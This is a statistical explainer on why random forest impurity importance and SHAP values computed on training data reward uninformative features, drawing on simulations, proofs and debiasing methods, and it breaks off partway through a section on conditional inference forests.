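# Bias in random forest importance scores and SHAP values computed on training data, and how to correct it

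## What do impurity importance and SHAP values measure?

A random forest is a prediction model that grows many decision trees, each on its own random sample of the data, and averages their predictions. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced the method, which is still a standard choice for tabular data. Unlike a single small tree, a forest of five hundred deep trees is too large to read, so analysts summarise it with importance scores, one number for each input feature. The two they use most are based on impurity and SHAP values. Mean decrease in impurity (MDI), also called Gini importance, adds up how well a feature's splits separate the training cases by outcome. SHAP values divide each prediction among the features, and their average absolute value over many cases gives a second importance score. When analysts compute these scores on the data used to grow the trees, both assign importance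 to features that carry no information about the outcome.

The scikit-learn documentation page *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* trains a forest to predict who survived the Titanic, after adding two columns of random numbers to the passenger data. One column has three possible values, and the other has a different value for every passenger, like an ID number. Neither is related to survival. The forest is a reasonable model, with an accuracy of 1.000 on the training passengers and 0.814 on held-out passengers. Yet MDI ranks the ID-like column among the most important features, far above the random column with three values. When each column is shuffled in turn among the held-out passengers, the forest loses the most accuracy from shuffling sex and ticket class, and almost none from shuffling either random column.

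In *Beware Default Random Forest Importances*, Parr, Turgutlu and colleagues (2018) found the same problem with data on New York apartment listings. When their forest predicted whether a listing would draw low, medium or high interest, a column of random numbers ranked above the numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms. The random column came last when they predicted rent instead, so the problem is not always visible. They also note that MDI is the default score in both scikit-learn and R's random forest package, which means many people have never looked at any other.

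SHAP values are newer than impurity importance and have a firmer theoretical basis, but they can be biased too. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (Loecher, 2020) found that they assign importance to passenger IDs in the real Titanic data. The problem is still open, and recent papers propose new corrections, including *Just add noise* (Li and Melikechi, 2026) and *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026).

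### How a forest grows its trees

A decision tree sends each case through a series of yes/no questions about single features, such as whether a passenger's age is at most 30. Each question is an inner node of the tree, and each path of answers ends in a leaf. A leaf predicts the mean response of the training cases that ended up in it. If the response is a yes/no outcome coded as 1 or 0, that mean is the share of positive cases.

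The algorithm grows each tree greedily, one node at a time, as described in *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2019). At each node, it draws a random subset of the features, tries the possible splits on each of them, and keeps the split that most reduces impurity, a measure of how mixed the responses in a node are. It then repeats the procedure in the two child nodes. It stops when all the responses in a node are identical, or when a split would leave too few cases in a child. Many forests set that minimum leaf size at a single case, which lets the trees grow very deep.

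The number of possible splits on a feature depends on its cardinality, the number of distinct values it takes. In a node of 100 cases, a continuous feature whose values all differ has 99 possible thresholds, one between each pair of neighbouring values, while a yes/no feature has one possible split. For a categorical feature with K unordered levels, Li and Melikechi give the maximum as 2^(K−1) − 1, the number of ways to divide the levels into two groups.

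If every tree saw the same data, the trees would be much alike and averaging them would gain little. The random subset of features is one remedy, and the bootstrap sample is another. To grow a tree on n cases, the algorithm draws n times from the training data with replacement, so some cases come up twice or more and others not at all. A given case escapes a single draw with probability 1 − 1/n, and it escapes all n draws with probability

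$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n}\;\longrightarrow\; e^{-1}\approx 0.368 .$$

With 100 cases, the probability that a bootstrap sample omits a given case is already 0.366. Each case is therefore in-bag (used to grow the tree) for about 63% of the trees and out-of-bag (OOB) for the other 37%. In a forest of 500 trees, roughly 316 were trained on a given passenger's outcome and 184 were not. When the forest predicts that outcome, nearly two thirds of the average comes from trees that were trained on it. The remaining trees can be used to test predictions for that passenger without a separate test set, and Breiman's internal estimates of error and importance relied on them.

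### Mean decrease in impurity

Impurity can be defined in several ways. Here it is the variance of the responses in a node, which equals p(1−p) for a 0/1 response with a share p of positives. The Gini index, which gives Gini importance its name, sums this product over both classes and so equals 2p(1−p). The factor of two does not affect how features are ranked.

Write I(t) for the impurity of node t and n_t for the number of in-bag cases in it, with L and R for its left and right children. The split at t then reduces impurity by

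$$\Delta(t)= I(t)-\frac{n_L}{n_t}\,I(L)-\frac{n_R}{n_t}\,I(R).$$

The MDI of a feature k adds up these reductions over all the nodes that split on k. It weights each node by the share of the sample that reaches it, and it averages the sum over the B trees of the forest:

$$\mathrm{MDI}(k)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\;\sum_{t\in T_b,\;v(t)=k}\frac{n_t}{n}\,\Delta(t),$$

where v(t) is the feature on which node t splits. A split near the root moves many cases and can earn a lot. A split deep in the tree moves few and earns little, but there are far more of them.

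Summing the weighted reductions over every split in one tree gives the impurity at the root minus the impurity remaining in the leaves, because the impurities of the nodes in between cancel. If the tree has grown until every leaf is pure, the features' scores sum to the whole variance of the response in the bootstrap sample. MDI therefore measures how a tree divides the variance of its own training data among the features. No term in the sum can be negative, since the best split never increases the weighted impurity, and the calculation uses no new data.

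Impurity importance predates random forests. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, trace it to the 1984 book in which Breiman and his co-authors described classification and regression trees. It is quick to calculate for forests because the algorithm already computes every reduction while growing the trees. Breiman and Adele Cutler, who developed the forest software together, recommended it as a quick score "often very consistent with the permutation importance measure". Parr and colleagues quote this with some emphasis on "often".

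### An example split

One small split will serve for the rest of the calculations. A node holds 10 in-bag cases, 5 of them positive. The tree splits it on a noise feature, that is, a feature statistically independent of the response. (A simulation in which every feature is of this kind is a null case.) By chance the two children come out uneven:

| Node | In-bag cases | Positive cases | Share positive, p | Impurity, p(1−p) |
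|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent | 10 | 5 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Left child | 4 | 3 | 0.750 | 0.1875 |
| Right child | 6 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.222 |

The reduction in impurity is 0.25 − 0.4·0.1875 − 0.6·0.222 = 0.042. There is a shorter way to the same number. Because p(1−p) = p − p², and because the children's shares average out to the parent's share, the plain p terms cancel and only the squares stay:

$$\Delta = 0.4\cdot 0.5625+0.6\cdot 0.1111-0.25=0.042 .$$

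This second form shows that the reduction is the variance of the children's means around the parent's mean. Any difference between those means, real or accidental, makes it positive. In a tree grown on 100 cases, the node has a weight of 10/100, so this split adds about 0.004 to the noise feature's MDI. That is small compared with the tree's root impurity, which is at most 0.25, but the forest contains many such splits.

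### Path contributions

MDI describes the forest as a whole. It cannot explain why the forest gave one particular passenger a poor chance of survival. Saabas, the author of the Python package treeinterpreter, proposed a simple way to do that. Follow the case from the root to its leaf, note how the mean response changes at each step, and credit each change to the feature that the tree split on there. For a feature k in a tree T, the path contribution to the prediction for case x is

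$$f_{T,k}(x)=\sum_{t\in \mathrm{path}(x),\;v(t)=k}\big[\mu(\text{next node})-\mu(t)\big],$$

where μ(t) is the mean response of the in-bag cases in node t. Other names for the same quantity are Saabas value and conditional feature contribution. The contributions of all the features, added to the mean at the root, give back the tree's prediction exactly, and for a forest one averages over the trees.

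Loecher reprints Saabas's illustration of a tree that predicts house prices. The mean price at the root is 22.60. For one house, the split on the number of rooms lowers the estimate by 2.64, the split on the share of lower-status residents by 5.04, and the split on air pollution by 1.96. The result is the leaf's value of 12.95, up to rounding. Unlike MDI scores, these contributions have a sign and are in the units of the response.

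In the example split, the noise feature contributes 0.75 − 0.50 = +0.25 to the prediction for a case that goes left and 0.333 − 0.50 = −0.167 for a case that goes right. These contributions sum to zero over the ten in-bag cases, and Li and colleagues note that this is true for any feature in any tree. A ranking built from path contributions therefore has to use their absolute values or weight them in some other way.

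The method's weakness is that a feature's credit depends on its position in the tree. Lundberg and colleagues showed this with two small models of a patient's risk. In Model A, the risk is 80 if the patient has both fever and cough and 0 otherwise, and the tree splits on fever first. Model B is the same except that cough adds 10 points, with or without fever, and the tree splits on cough first. The four combinations of symptoms are equally common. For a patient with both symptoms, Model A's estimate rises from 20 to 40 at the fever split and from 40 to 80 at the cough split, so cough receives 40 points. Model B's estimate rises from 25 to 50 at the cough split and from 50 to 90 at the fever split, so cough receives only 25 points, even though Model B relies more on cough.

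### SHAP values

SHAP values remove that dependence by averaging over every order in which the features could be revealed. The idea comes from game theory, where Shapley values divide the winnings of a team among its players. Here the players are the features and the winnings are the difference between one prediction and the average prediction. Let f_x(S) stand for the model's expected output when only the features in the set S have the values they take in case x and the rest are unknown. With M features in all, forming the set N, the SHAP value of feature i is

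$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[f_x(S\cup\{i\})-f_x(S)\big].$$

The term in brackets is the change in the expected prediction from adding feature i to the known features S. The fraction in front is the share of all M! orderings in which exactly the features in S come before i. With two features there are two orderings, each with weight one half. For the patient with both symptoms in Model B, cough adds 25 if it comes first and 45 if it comes after fever, so its SHAP value is the average, 35.

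Lundberg, Erion and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable AI for Trees*, state three properties and a theorem that, for a given f_x, only this formula satisfies all of them:

- **Local accuracy:** the SHAP values of a case, added to the average prediction, equal the model's prediction for that case.
- **Consistency:** if the model changes so that adding feature i to any set S shifts the expected output by at least as much as before, the value of i does not fall.
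- **Missingness:** if adding feature i never changes f_x(S), whatever S contains, the value of i is zero.

Path contributions satisfy local accuracy and missingness but not consistency, because each tree uses only one ordering of the features, the one along the path. They equal SHAP values when the features are yes/no and the forest is infinite, with fully grown trees and random splits, because every ordering then occurs equally often. Real forests are finite and use greedy splits, so their path contributions only approximate SHAP values.

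Global SHAP importance is the average absolute SHAP value over the four kinds of patient. The two risk models have the following scores.

| Score | Model A: fever | Model A: cough | Model B: fever | Model B: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path contribution, patient with both symptoms | 20 | 40 | 40 | 25 |
| SHAP value, same patient | 30 | 30 | 30 | 35 |
| MDI | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
| Global SHAP importance | 20 | 20 | 20 | 25 |

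MDI has the same defect as path contributions. Its score for cough drops from 800 to 625 when cough becomes more important. Lundberg and his co-authors showed Model A to 34 people recruited online and asked them to divide the 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which matches the SHAP values.

The missingness property of SHAP values concerns the fitted model, not the response. A feature that no tree splits on gets a SHAP value of zero, but the property doesn't guarantee zero for a noise feature that some tree splits on, because that feature affects the tree's output.

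### Two versions of TreeSHAP

The formula doesn't specify how to compute f_x(S), the expected output when some features are unknown. It also sums over every subset of the features, and 100 features have about 10^30 subsets. TreeSHAP, the algorithm Lundberg and colleagues published in 2018, solves both problems for trees.

The path-dependent version of TreeSHAP uses the training counts stored in each tree to estimate the model's output when only the features in a subset S are known. A case starts at the root and follows its own branch wherever the tree splits on a feature in S. Where the tree splits on an unknown feature, the algorithm takes both branches and averages the results, weighted by how many training cases went each way. Instead of going through the subsets one by one, it descends each tree once and tracks what proportion of the subsets of each size would reach each leaf. The running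 time then grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, whereas the running time of the direct calculation grows exponentially with the number of features. In one reported test, a model of 1,000 trees of depth 10 on 100 features took 0.08 seconds to explain.

The interventional version appeared in the 2019 paper under the name Independent Tree SHAP. It uses a set of reference cases, called a background sample. For each reference case, the algorithm combines the values of the features in S from the case being explained with the values of all other features from the reference case, then runs the result down the tree. The average of the tree's predictions over the background sample is f_x(S). Lundberg and colleagues used 200 reference cases in their experiments. The method treats the features in S as independent of the others. Loecher (2023), in *Debiasing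 SHAP scores in random forests*, calls the resulting SHAP values marginal and warns that they can mislead when features are strongly correlated.

The example split shows how each version of TreeSHAP uses the training data. Suppose the split is a complete tree with two leaves, which predict 0.75 and 0.333. Path-dependent TreeSHAP weights the leaves by their training counts, 4 and 6, so the average prediction is 0.50. The noise feature's SHAP values are +0.25 on the left and −0.167 on the right, the same as its path contributions. If the interventional version uses a background sample that falls half on each side, the average prediction becomes 0.542 and the SHAP values become +0.208 and −0.208. The background sample changes the baseline, but the leaf predictions still come from the responses of the ten in-bag cases.

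### From single predictions to a ranking

To rank features, analysts take the absolute SHAP values of a feature j and average them over N cases:

$$I_j=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left|\phi_j(x_i)\right| .$$

This is global SHAP importance. For the two-leaf tree with path-dependent values, the noise feature's importance is 0.4·0.25 + 0.6·0.167 = 0.2 over the ten in-bag cases. This number can't be compared directly with the same tree's MDI of 0.042 because the units differ. If the response is rent in dollars, SHAP importance is in dollars and MDI is in squared dollars, so only the rankings are comparable. MDI also always uses each tree's in-bag cases, whereas an analyst can compute SHAP values for any cases. If those cases are the training set, each case's SHAP values come from all the trees, about 63% of which were grown using that case.

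Permutation importance, or mean decrease in accuracy (MDA), measures how much accuracy a forest loses on held-out or OOB cases when the values of one feature are shuffled among them. It requires no retraining, but it is slower to compute than MDI because the forest has to predict all the cases again for every feature.

Researchers compare such scores on simulated data, where they know which features are informative. They compute the AUC for feature ranking, which is the probability that a randomly chosen informative feature scores higher than a randomly chosen noise feature. An AUC of 1 means that every informative feature scores higher than every noise feature, 0.5 is no better than a random order, and a value below 0.5 means that noise features tend to score higher.

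## Why does impurity importance reward features that carry no information?

Noise features get high impurity scores for three reasons that compound one another. A split can never lower a feature's MDI, even if it separates the cases purely by chance. Features with many possible splits are more likely to have one that separates the cases well by chance. Deep trees also contain many splits, whose gains add up. The effect is easiest to see in a simulation from *Bias in random forest variable importance measures* (Strobl, Boulesteix and colleagues, 2007) that later papers have often reused.

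### The five-feature experiment

Each simulated data set has 120 cases, a yes/no response and five features. X1 is continuous, and X2 to X5 are categorical, with 2, 4, 10 and 20 unordered categories respectively. In the null case, every case has a 50% chance of a positive response, whatever its features. In the power case, X2 is informative, and the chance of a positive response is 0.5 − r in one of its categories and 0.5 + r in the other, with r between 0.05 and 0.2. Strobl and colleagues generated 1,000 data sets of each kind and grew forests on them with R's standard random forest package.

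In the null case, the average MDI was much higher for the continuous feature and for the features with many categories, although a fair score would be similar for all five features. The forest also split on these features more often, but this difference was less pronounced.

In the power case with r = 0.2, X2 has a strong effect, splitting the cases into a group with 30% positives and a group with 70%. But its average MDI was only slightly higher than in the null case, and MDI did not distinguish it from the noise features. Loecher (2020), in *Unbiased variable importance for random forests*, repeated the experiment with 35% and 65%, and X2 had the lowest average MDI of all five features.

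The preference for noise features also makes the predictions less accurate. With r = 0.2, the forests misclassified 40% of new cases, while a rule that uses only X2 would misclassify 30%.

The same thing happens with real data. Loecher used data on 876 sites in a plant's mitochondrial RNA to predict whether the cell edits each site. Most of the features are neighbouring nucleotides, with four possible values each, but two are continuous measures of folding energy. When Loecher added a shuffled copy of one of these two, MDI ranked the copy fourth among 44 features.

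### What one split on noise is worth

To separate the causes, start with a single split that nobody has optimised. A node holds n cases whose responses are independent draws with variance σ². The split sends n_L cases left and n_R right, according to a noise feature and a threshold chosen before looking at the responses. The reduction in impurity, which is the variance of the children's means, simplifies to

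$$\Delta=\frac{n_L\,n_R}{n^2}\,(\bar y_L-\bar y_R)^2 .$$

Since the feature is unrelated to the response, both children draw their responses from the same distribution. The difference between their means is zero on average, but its square is not:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar y_L-\bar y_R)^2\big]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n_L}+\frac{\sigma^2}{n_R}=\frac{\sigma^2\,n}{n_L\,n_R}.$$

Multiplying the two expressions cancels the sizes of the children:

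$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta]=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

The true reduction is zero, so this whole amount is bias. In a node of 10 cases with σ² = 0.25, the bias is 0.025. The reduction of 0.042 in the earlier example was larger than average but not unusual.

Strobl (2005) derived the same result for the Gini index differently in *Statistical Sources of Variable Selection Bias in Classification Tree Algorithms*. The variance of n cases around their own mean underestimates the true variance σ² by σ²/n on average, because the mean is fitted to those cases. The parent's impurity is therefore underestimated by σ²/n. Each child's impurity is underestimated by more because the child has fewer cases, and the two underestimates, weighted by node size, total 2σ²/n. The children therefore look purer than the parent by σ²/n, even though the true impurity is the same. If an algorithm makes one child per category,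 each extra child adds another σ²/n, which directly favors features with many categories. The forests considered here make two children at every split, so the expected reduction in impurity from a fixed split is the same for a yes/no feature as for an ID number.

The number of cases can still differ between features if some values are missing and the software evaluates each feature only on the cases that have a value for it. A feature with many missing values then has a smaller n and a larger expected reduction, but also fewer thresholds to choose from. In the simulations Strobl reviewed, trees chose a noise feature more often as more of its values went missing, so the smaller sample mattered more than the lost thresholds.

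Averaging over many trees does not remove the bias. Averaging improves predictions because some trees' estimates for a case are too high and others are too low, so the errors partly cancel. Reductions in impurity are never negative, so an uninformative feature's scores cannot cancel across trees. Loecher describes the bias as overfitting for this reason, and notes that a forest's well-known resistance to overfitting applies to its predictions but not to its default importance score.

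### The best of many splits

A tree keeps the best split it can find, so a feature that offers more candidate splits has more chances to reduce impurity by luck. A node of four cases, two of them positive, is small enough to work out in full.

Take a yes/no noise feature that divides the cases two and two. With probability 1/3 both positives fall on the same side, and the reduction is 0.25. Otherwise each side gets one positive, and the reduction is zero. The average is 0.083. (This is a little above σ²/n, which is 0.0625 here, because the node always contains exactly two positives.)

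A continuous noise feature puts the four cases in a random order, and the tree can split them at three thresholds. In two of the six possible orders of positives and negatives, the positives are together at one end, and the middle threshold reduces impurity by 0.25. In the other four, the best split separates a single case at one end and reduces impurity by 0.083. The best reduction therefore averages 0.139, two thirds more than for the yes/no feature.

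When the tree chooses between the two features at the node, the continuous one has the larger impurity reduction with probability 6/9 and the yes/no feature with probability 2/9. They tie with probability 1/9. So the continuous feature is used for more splits, and its average impurity reduction per split is larger. This is probably why the bias in MDI is stronger than the bias in the number of splits.

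Strobl and colleagues compare this to multiple testing, where a researcher who runs enough tests will find a significant result by chance. Here, each possible split at a node is a test. A feature with unordered categories allows one split if it has two categories, seven if it has four, up to 511 if it has ten, and up to 524,287 if it has twenty. A continuous feature measured on 120 cases allows up to 119.

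The frequencies of the categories matter too. According to Nembrini, König and Wright (2018), in *The revival of the Gini importance?*, impurity scores for genetic markers favour those whose rarer variant is relatively common. A likely explanation is that a rare variant is absent from most small nodes, so the tree cannot split on that marker there. The expected reduction from a fixed split cannot explain the preference, because it does not depend on how the split divides the cases.

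### Continuous against categorical noise in large samples

The preference for continuous features strengthens as the data grow. Li and Melikechi proved that, in the null case, the probability that a tree makes its first split on a continuous feature rather than a categorical one tends to 1 as the number of cases goes to infinity.

Their proof compares n times the best reduction for the two kinds of feature. Scale the response to mean 0 and variance 1. Sort the n cases by a continuous noise feature, and let S_k be the sum of the first k responses. For a threshold after the k-th case,

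$$n\,\Delta_k=\frac{S_k^2}{k}+\frac{(S_n-S_k)^2}{n-k}-\frac{S_n^2}{n}.$$

Each of the three fractions has an expected value of 1, so for any fixed k the total is 1 on average, in agreement with σ²/n. But the tree takes the largest total over all k. Because the feature is unrelated to the response, sorting by it puts the responses in random order, and S_k is a random walk. By the law of the iterated logarithm, S_k²/k keeps returning to values near 2 log log k, however large k becomes. The maximum of S_k²/k therefore grows without bound as n increases, and so does n times the best reduction.

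A categorical feature with K categories has at most 2^(K−1) − 1 possible splits, regardless of n. For each split, the first two fractions add up to 2 on average. The largest of these sums cannot exceed the total over all splits, so its expected value is at most 2(2^(K−1) − 1). So n times the best reduction stays bounded for the categorical feature, while for the continuous feature it keeps growing with n.

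The growth is extremely slow, though, with 2 log log n rising from about 3.1 for 120 cases to only 5.3 for a million. For a feature with 20 categories, the bound in the proof is about a million, so we can't tell from the theorem whether such a feature or a continuous one would score higher in a sample of ordinary size. In the five-feature experiment, both the continuous feature and those with many categories benefited. The theorem is most informative about features with few categories, especially yes/no features, whose single split has an average value of exactly 1.

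Li and Melikechi extend the result from the first split to whole trees, provided that depth is limited and the tree splits only nodes holding at least a fixed share of all cases. The categorical features' share of the total MDI then tends to zero. The proof also shows that the lucky splits are very uneven. If both children hold a substantial share of the cases, n times the reduction stays bounded even for a continuous feature. It can exceed every bound only when one child holds a handful of cases at one end of the range, because their mean varies much more than the mean of a large group. On noise, the tree therefore tends to cut off a few extreme cases, then a few more from the large remaining group, and so on.

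If all features are continuous, interchangeable and jointly independent of the response, each receives the same share of the total impurity importance on average.

The theorems assume that every tree sees all the cases and features, which is not true of a random forest, so the evidence for forests comes from simulations. With 200 cases, 25 continuous features and 25 yes/no features, a standard forest regularly ranked all the continuous features above every yes/no feature, even though 20 of the continuous features were noise and five of the yes/no features were informative.

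### Bias from the bootstrap

Strobl and colleagues found that drawing each tree's cases with replacement is another source of bias. To isolate this effect, they used a χ² test, without growing any trees, to check each categorical feature of the null case for association with the response. On the original data, the p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as expected for unrelated variables. On bootstrap samples of the same data, the p-values shifted towards zero, and the shift was larger for features with more categories.

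Any sample shows some accidental association between a feature and the response. A bootstrap sample exaggerates these associations because it omits some cases and duplicates others. When a feature has more categories, each category contains fewer cases, so duplicating a single case changes the proportions more.

The number of copies of a case in a bootstrap sample averages 1, but the square of that number averages almost 2. The mean of a group in the bootstrap sample therefore has about twice the variance it would have with distinct cases, and the expected impurity reduction from a fixed split at the root rises from σ²/n to about 2σ²/n. More data will not remove this factor of two. The shift in the χ² tests disappears when each tree gets a subsample drawn without replacement.

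In ordinary forests this bias is minor. The MDI scores looked much the same whether sampling was done with or without replacement, because the preference for features with many splits was far stronger. The calculation also suggests that the doubling hardly changes which feature is chosen, since it applies to the splits on every feature. The effect became clear only in forests that choose their features by the p-values of significance tests.

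### How the gains add up in a deep tree

A fixed split on a noise feature adds the same small amount to the feature's expected MDI whether it is at the root or between the last two cases in a branch. MDI weights each split by the share of cases that reach it, so deep splits get less weight, but on noise their expected impurity reduction is larger by the same factor. In a node of n_t cases, the expected reduction is σ²/n_t and the weight is n_t/n, so the product is σ²/n for a node of any size.

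A tree grown on n cases until every leaf contains a single case has n − 1 splits. If it placed them without looking at the responses, their impurity decreases would add up to (n − 1)σ²/n on average, which is the expected variance of the sample. The total is the same for every tree with pure leaves, so choosing the best splits only changes which features receive the credit and how early in the tree they receive it.

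In the null case, therefore, a tree grown to purity hands out the entire variance of its sample as importance, and all of it goes to noise features. Stopping earlier reduces the amount. Li and colleagues proved a bound on how much noise features can receive in total, for a tree of maximum depth d whose leaves hold at least m cases. With n cases, p features and a constant C,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sup_{T}\sum_{k\ \mathrm{noise}}\mathrm{MDI}(k,T)\Big]\;\le\; C\,\frac{d\,\log(np)}{m}.$$

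The supremum is over all trees that satisfy the two limits, so the bound holds even for a tree built to maximize the importance of noise features.

The proof begins with a single node of N cases. Sorting the cases by a noise feature leaves the responses in random order, so by a standard inequality for averages, the probability that the best reduction exceeds δ falls exponentially in δN. The nodes depend on the data, so the argument has to cover every node the tree could have produced. Each node is a box in the space of features, with sides set by at most d features and by values that occur in the data, so there are roughly (np)^d different boxes. Allowing for all of them raises the largest plausible reduction in a node of N cases to about d·log(np)/N. When this is multiplied by the node's weight, N/n, N cancels again and each split contributes at most about d·log(np)/n. A tree with at least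 m cases per leaf has at most n/m leaves, and therefore fewer than n/m splits, which gives the bound.

If the features are categorical with a limited number of categories, log(np) becomes log p. With 1,000 cases and 50 features, this lowers the logarithm from 10.8 to 3.9. Li and colleagues also proved that when no feature is informative and m is not too small, some tree gives noise features an importance of at least a constant times log(p)/m. This lower bound shows that the dependence on leaf size is not a by-product of a loose proof.

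The bound's form is useful, but its value is too large to be informative. With the noise variance set to 1, C is at least 512 in the proof. For 1,000 cases, 50 features and a depth of 10, each leaf would have to hold more than 55,000 cases for the bound to drop below 1.

It also requires that the noise features be independent of each other and of the informative features, and that the trees use subsamples drawn without replacement instead of bootstrap samples. Independence from the informative features matters because each split is chosen using only the data in its node. Within a node, a noise feature related to an informative one can be associated with the response even though it has no association overall, and sorting by it then no longer gives a random order. Li and colleagues call the independence assumption a limitation, since correlated features are common in practice.

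Their simulation agrees with the theory. It uses 200 cases and five features similar to Strobl's, with only the yes/no feature informative. The MDI of the four noise features fell sharply as the minimum leaf size rose from 1 to 50, and increased as the maximum depth rose from 1 to 20.

### Why infinite data give a different answer

The earlier paper *Understanding variable importances in forests of randomized trees* (Louppe, Wehenkel and colleagues, 2013) proved that irrelevant features have an MDI of exactly zero, but its proof is for a different kind of tree and unlimited data.

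In a totally randomized tree, the algorithm picks the feature for each node at random from those not yet used on the path, without looking at the response. All features are categorical, and the node gets one child for every category. The tree stops when it has used every feature on every path. Louppe and colleagues measure impurity by entropy, although the result also holds for variance and the Gini index. The reduction from a split is then the mutual information I(X; Y), the amount by which knowing X lowers the uncertainty about Y. With infinitely many cases and trees, the MDI of a feature X_m is

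$$\mathrm{MDI}(X_m)=\sum_{B\,\not\ni\, X_m}\frac{|B|!\,(p-|B|-1)!}{p!}\; I(X_m;Y\mid B),$$

where B runs over all sets of the other features. The weights are the same as in the SHAP formula, because random trees also use the features in every order equally often. A feature's MDI is zero if and only if it adds no information about the response, whichever other features are already known.

This definition of irrelevance is stricter than independence from the response. Suppose the response is positive exactly when two fair coin flips differ. Each flip alone is independent of the response, so both are noise by the definition of a noise feature used so far. But together they determine the response, and the formula rightly gives each a positive score.

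The result depends on infinite data, which makes the chance reduction σ²/n zero in every node. Infinite data also changes the sum of the importance scores. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), Louppe's thesis, shows that the features' scores then add up to the information they jointly carry about the response. The uncertainty that no feature can resolve stays in the leaves. In a finite sample, a tree grown to purity has no uncertainty left in its leaves, so the features' scores include that uncertainty too. A larger sample doesn't solve the problem if the trees also grow deeper, because their leaves still contain only a few cases.

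Choosing candidate features at random also affects the scores. Suppose X1 determines the response and X2 is a slightly noisy copy of X1. Totally randomized trees give the two almost equal scores. If the tree instead splits on the better of the two, it always splits on X1 first, which leaves nothing to explain, so X2 scores zero. If there is also an irrelevant third feature and the tree compares two features drawn at random at each node, X1 is sometimes left out of the first draw. The tree then splits on X2 first, so X2 has a positive score again. A noise feature with zero importance can therefore change the scores of other features, even with infinite data.

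### Where the noise variance goes

Li and Melikechi worked out what happens when the sample grows but the trees always continue to purity, as they do by default in much forest software. Their example has two features with equal effects:

$$Y=X+Z+\varepsilon .$$

X is a standard normal variable, Z is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and ε is standard normal noise. All three are independent and have a variance of 1, so the variance of Y is 3.

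Scornet (2020) proved in *Trees, forests, and impurity-based variable importance in regression* that MDI decomposes the variance of the response when the features are independent and do not interact. By that standard, X and Z should each receive 1, and neither should receive credit for the noise.

At the root, splitting on Z reduces the impurity by 1. The best split on X is at zero, where the two halves have means of about +0.80 and −0.80, so it reduces the impurity by 0.64. In a large sample the tree therefore splits on Z first. Z is then constant within each child, so the tree can never split on it again, and Z's MDI stays at 1.

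Every later split has to be on X. The tree grows until its leaves are pure, so these splits remove all of the remaining impurity, including the part due to ε. X is therefore credited with both its own variance of 1 and the noise variance of 1. The final shares are 2/3 for X and 1/3 for Z, and more data only bring the scores closer to these values. When Li and Melikechi made Z continuous by adding a little random noise to it, both shares converged to 1/2.

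The general theorem covers any model Y = f(X) + g(Z) + ε with a continuous X and a yes/no Z, if splitting on Z is better than the best split on X. The MDI of Z tends to the variance of g(Z), and that of X tends to the variance of f(X) plus the noise variance σ². The distortion is worse when the features are weaker relative to the noise. Even if X has no effect, its MDI tends to σ², so it outranks Z whenever σ² is larger than the variance of g(Z).

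Similar arithmetic explains the power case of the five-feature experiment. X2's two categories have 30% and 70% positives, so X2 explains 0.04 of a total variance of 0.25. If a tree splits on X2 first and then continues to purity, the remaining 0.21 goes to the four noise features. Even if it were divided equally, each would get about 0.053, more than X2 does.

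## Can the bias be removed by changing the trees or the data?

Noise features get importance because trees make many small splits, and the search for each split favours features with many thresholds. An analyst can change how the trees grow, or change the data to give every feature the same number of thresholds. The simplest step is to stop growing the trees earlier.

### Larger leaves and shallower trees

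A split that ignores the responses adds σ²/n to a noise feature's expected MDI. With at least m cases per leaf, a tree has fewer than n/m splits, so such splits add less than σ²/m in total. For a yes/no response with σ² = 0.25, this upper limit falls from 0.25 with single-case leaves to 0.025 with ten-case leaves. Real trees search for the best split, so they give noise features more than this, but larger leaves still reduce the total.

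Li and colleagues expect the bias to be very small when the minimum leaf size is above √n, which is about 32 for 1,000 cases. An analyst can also keep the trees deep for prediction and compute MDI from only their upper levels, which are the first five of about ten in a balanced tree on 1,000 cases.

They tested larger leaves on 1,000 simulated cases with 50 features, where the j-th feature takes j + 1 distinct values. Five of the first ten features are informative, so most noise features have more distinct values than the informative ones, which is the hardest arrangement for MDI. With single-case leaves, the AUC for feature ranking was 0.12 for a yes/no response and 0.09 for a numeric one, so noise features usually ranked above informative ones. With at least 100 cases per leaf, the AUC rose to 0.63 and 0.40. In a second test, with simulated responses but real measurements from 3,912 regions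 of the fruit fly genome, it rose from 0.60 to 0.88 for a yes/no response and from 0.71 to 0.97 for a numeric one.

The value of 0.40 is still worse than a random order would give. Larger leaves reduce the total credit that noise features receive but don't change which of them receive it. Li and Melikechi's theorem, in which categorical noise features lose their entire share to continuous ones, already assumes trees of limited depth with large nodes.

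Stopping tree growth early also prevents some splits on informative features. The MDI of these features falls more slowly than that of noise features, but an effect that occurs only in a small group of cases could disappear. Li and colleagues did not measure how much predictive accuracy the shallower forests lost.

### Conditional inference forests

An ordinary tree decides which feature to split on and where to split it in a single search. Hothorn, Hornik and Zeileis, in *party*, the guide to their R package of that name, describe a tree that makes the two decisions separately. At each node, the algorithm takes these steps:

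1. It tests each feature for association with the response and computes a p-value.
2. It adjusts the p-values for the number of features, and stops if the smallest is not below a chosen level, usually 0.05.
3. Otherwise it selects the feature with the smallest p-value.
4. It searches for the best cut point on that feature alone, splits the node, and repeats the procedure in both children.

The test compares the observed association with the associations that would arise if the responses were shuffled among the cases in the node. For a feature j, the statistic is

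$$T_j=\sum_{i} g_j(x_{ij})\,h(y_i).$$

By default, g_j leaves a numeric feature as it is and turns a feature with K categories into K indicator columns, while h leaves a numeric response unchanged. The mean and covariance of T_j over all possible shuffles have exact formulas, so the algorithm doesn't need to shuffle anything. For a numeric feature and a numeric or 0/1 response, the formulas reduce the squared, standardised statistic to

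$$\frac{(T_j-\mathbb{E}\,T_j)^2}{\mathrm{Var}\,T_j}=(n_t-1)\,r^2,$$

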